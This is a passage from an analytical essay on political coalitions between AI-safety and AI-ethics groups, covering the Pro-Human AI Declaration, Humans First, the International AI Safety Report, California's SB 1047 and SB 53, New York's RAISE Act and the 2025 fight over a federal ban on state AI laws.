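Most of these demands concern products already on sale, so it would be unfair to accuse the institute of ignoring present harms here. Several would help the bank's rejected applicants. The bank could not avoid liability by blaming the software, and investigators would have to be able to find out why the system refused people and who was responsible. The principle on honest claims addresses Raji and colleagues' complaint about products that don't work as advertised.

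But none of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* mentions bias or discrimination. A bank whose system refused more black applicants could arguably comply with the whole declaration if it explained how the system came to do so and accepted legal responsibility for the software. The declaration also omits the pay and treatment of content moderators. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American federation of unions, partly filled the gap with its own statement, which raises discrimination and civil rights and appears with its endorsement on the declaration's website.

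The omission of discrimination is strange, given that the meeting's guests included specialists in algorithmic justice. It was possibly left out because conservatives and progressives have fought over discrimination for decades and find it easier to agree about protecting children from chatbots. If so, the institute gained conservative partners by leaving out the subject that ethics researchers had done most to document. This is a guess, because Nguyen does not mention any argument about discrimination when describing the drafting.

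### Who signed and who did not

Whittaker is the declaration's most prominent signatory from the present-harms side. In 2023 she accused Hinton of overlooking harms to people less powerful than himself. She signed the declaration alongside Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Bannon.

Her signature does not mean she had changed her mind about extinction. Signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the institute issued the preamble, which warns of a race to replace humans, in its own name. This separated the demands from one group's reasons for making them. The pause letter did not separate them, which made it harder for critics who agreed with some of its requests to sign. The declaration comes much closer than the letter to an incompletely theorised agreement.

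As of 19 April 2026, the Future of Life Institute's published list of endorsers included several organisations and people concerned with consumer rights, democracy or civil liberties. The organisations included Public Citizen, Common Cause, TechEquity and Tech Justice Law. The legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed as individuals.

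None of the four people who wrote the 2023 statement against the pause letter was on that list, and neither were Buolamwini, Raji, Narayanan or Kapoor. The ACLU and EPIC were also missing from the organisations, although their staff had been on the guest list. But these absences don't show that anyone refused to endorse the declaration. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank whose staff were also on the guest list, had not endorsed it either, and agreement with Gebru's view of Silicon Valley is unlikely to be the reason.

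By 5 December 2026, nine months after the declaration was published, 908 people and 313 organisations supported it. It has less political weight than the number of organisations suggests, because the April list counted some organisations twice and included a travel agent and an instrument-parts business. Support from the teachers' union and Public Citizen matters more to a legislator than the total.

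The declaration therefore brought Tegmark's institute together with groups that campaign against some present harms, but with few of the researchers who study bias. Another appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, drew a similar mix. Its *Individual Signatories* page lists Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, alongside the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US.

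### A reason to stay away

A group can take long-term risks seriously and still distrust those who prioritize them. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated decisions affect people, set out this position six months before the declaration. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they thought this became impossible when longtermists treated existential risk as categorically more important.

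They criticize the longtermist calculation that even a 1 percent chance of losing countless future lives outweighs any harm to people alive today. Like other critics, they object that expected benefits can't make up for violating somebody's rights, and that the 1 percent figure is only a judgement. They conclude that the two perspectives are "structurally at odds" because one is "designed to override the other".

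They also accuse longtermists of overlooking some routes to catastrophe. For example, human rights violations could weaken a democracy so much that it could not coordinate a response to an existential threat. The critics consider this chain about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, but say it gets less attention because it is harder to model. Kasirzadeh's accumulative theory follows similar reasoning, so at least some people who study existential risk take such chains seriously.

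Loi and colleagues make a strong case against letting this arithmetic decide everything, but a weaker one against signing a joint declaration. The 33 principles are unranked and require no calculation, so an organisation could support them while rejecting longtermism completely. Tegmark's argument from expected deaths does not depend on future generations either, though he still puts extinction first.

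The role of money is harder to assess. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had put $336 million into AI safety, and that a fellowship it funded had placed someone in the office of a senator who helped lead the Senate's work on AI. When the declaration came out, the Future of Life Institute was already running an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). Every signatory supported the same principles, but the institute was paying for the advertisements and could choose which ones to promote.

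Loi and colleagues also think that longtermism suits the companies because it concerns risks that don't threaten their profits. That explanation fits a vague statement on extinction better than it fits criminal penalties for executives or a ban on the technology that companies are racing to build. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reports that Silicon Valley executives and investors, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, set up Leading the Future, a political network to fight AI regulation. They would have little reason to do this if warnings about AI served only to distract people from regulating it.

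### What came of the declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried to show that the public agreed with the people it had invited. In its *New Poll* (2026), 80 percent of 1,004 likely American voters preferred AI that serves people, with humans in charge, protection for children and accountable companies, while 10 percent preferred fast progress with few rules. Trump voters preferred the first option by 73 to 14 percent. But the first option combined many attractive things, and an AI company would have described the second more favourably. On a separate, more specific question, 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be developed safely.

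The coalition also drew in people whose reasons differed from the institute's. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) invites the public to sign a petition supporting the principles. Ekō mentions runaway AI but focuses on surveillance, propaganda, energy bills and billionaires, so the same principles could appeal to someone who had never thought about superintelligence.

On 9 March, five days after the declaration, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Given the short interval, the plan was probably under way before the declaration. The form is a small example of incident reporting, a measure both sides support.

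The declaration has not yet produced a comparable change in federal law. Weingarten told Nguyen that its purpose was to build a coalition lawmakers would find harder to ignore than a single union. Whether it can do this depends on keeping the signatories together, and a related attempt shows how difficult that can be.

### A left-right alliance that lasted a month

Humans First, which grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, held a public meeting in a New York church in March 2026. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, represented Trump supporters. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, had become known through a left-wing climate movement. The audience included AI engineers and neighbours worried about electricity prices, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Half an hour in, David Sacks, one of the main architects of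 the White House's AI policy, attacked the group online as "a censorship power play".

A month later, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of grassroots conservatives. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), its new leader, Amy Kremer, said the original alliance was a good idea in theory, but that left and right worked in completely different ways and did not even use the same vocabulary. She did not blame disagreement about extinction.

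Money caused suspicion here too. Open Philanthropy had provided early funding for Humans First, so some Trump supporters suspected that wealthy effective altruists were using the project to sell regulation to conservatives. Kremer replied that the group had become independent before she joined and took no money from Open Philanthropy's main backer. AlgorithmWatch, whose politics are very different from those of Trump supporters, distrusts the same donors. A safety group funded by effective altruists may therefore have trouble finding partners on either side, whatever those partners think about superintelligence.

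A Florida bill divided people in yet another way. It would have required a parent's permission for children to have accounts with chatbot companions. Spitfire News reports that Kremer's supporters went to the Florida House speaker's office to demand a vote. Some opponents objected to age-checking software and digital identity cards. Both they and Kremer were arguing about a present danger, so the split had nothing to do with how likely AI was to escape control.

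### Research bodies

Writing a scientific report together requires less agreement than running a campaign together. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Its contributors include Raji, who thought in 2022 that fear of losing control of AI was extremely premature, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject numerical estimates of extinction risk. They could work on the same report partly because it summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies, so they didn't have to agree on which danger governments should deal with first.

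The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. It had chapters on loss of control and on weapons, but also on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage and the concentration of the AI market. The second edition, in February 2026, concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. It kept a chapter on loss of control but dropped the separate chapters on those five subjects. It still covered some present harms, including fake content, unreliable products and effects on jobs.

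The complaint that the report neglects fairness is therefore more justified for the second edition than for the first. A defender could answer that bias has a large literature of its own and that governments have fewer sources on the newest systems, much as the organisers at Bletchley argued that other bodies could deal with bias. That division of work is reasonable if ministers also get an equally authoritative report on fairness. Otherwise, ministers who read only this one will learn much more about AI escaping control than about the mortgage system.

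The change shows that people can contribute to a shared project and still have their subject covered less when someone changes the project's scope. It doesn't show that the two sides fell out. Ethics researchers who join such a project should therefore ask who decides its scope as well as who writes the chapters.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Russell leads, was a more direct attempt to bring the fields together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI. A shared association could help researchers meet when they would otherwise attend separate conferences and forums, but they may still work only on their own field's problems. Existing studies of co-authorship cover too little of the period since the conference to show whether members have started working together.

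### State laws on the most powerful models

California's bill SB 1047 is the case where the framing dispute is most likely to have contributed to a failure. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down.

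More than one camp supported the bill. Its co-sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode, and Economic Security California, which campaigns against corporate concentration and for help with the cost of living. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, LeCun and Ng opposed it.

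Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it singled out the largest models and ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or using sensitive data. People who focus on present harms make the same criticism of rules based on computing power. Newsom could not have made this objection if the bill had also covered smaller systems that make critical decisions.

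Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 may not have been the one that persuaded him. The companies and investors fighting the bill were much more powerful than its academic critics. In October 2025 he also vetoed SB 7, which did concern critical decisions. It would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Unions supported it and business groups opposed it. That veto suggests that a broader SB 1047 might also have failed, perhaps against even more opposition. Industry opposition explains both vetoes better than the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers.

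Wiener's next bill on powerful models, SB 53, was more modest and became law in September 2025. Encode and Economic Security California again co-sponsored it, and Anthropic supported it. Encode describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as a central figure behind the law. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarizes the main requirements of both laws and reports that New York had opened registration for large developers before its law's start date.

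| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety plans | Developers must publish them | Developers must publish them |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Other provisions | Protection for whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |

Both laws contain measures that both sides support, but apply them mainly to catastrophic risks from large models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A wrongful arrest or a biased mortgage decision falls far below that threshold. Economic Security California's support shows that a group concerned with corporate power can find such a law worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the law will do much for people harmed by ordinary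 software.

Industry continued to resist even these narrower laws. Leading the Future, the network that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz backed, chose Alex Bores as its first publicly announced target. Bores was running for Congress and had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly.

### The fight over a federal ban on state laws

The broadest cooperation over legislation came when both sides stood to lose laws they wanted. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban threatened rules on dangerous models as well as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and state laws on deepfakes. People who feared superintelligence and people who feared biased hiring software could both oppose it without discussing which danger was greater.

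Demand Progress drafted a letter against the ban, and more than 100 organisations signed it, including civil rights groups and unions. State attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors and child-safety campaigners also objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

That vote is the clearest success for a coalition whose members had different reasons, but safety and ethics groups can't take most of the credit. Many Republicans wanted to protect their states' powers or existing children's safety laws. It is also easier to unite people against a ban than behind a new law. The ban's opponents only had to agree that states should be free to regulate AI, and didn't have to settle what a federal law should require.

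The victory did not settle the matter, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In May 2026, more than 60 of his supporters signed a Humans First letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The same month, he cancelled a ceremony at which he was expected to sign an order on AI regulation. Democracy Now! reports that several technology executives, including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly warned him about it. Bannon and other Trump loyalists had asked for tighter control of AI in the president's own political language, but they had less influence than a few executives who had his attention.
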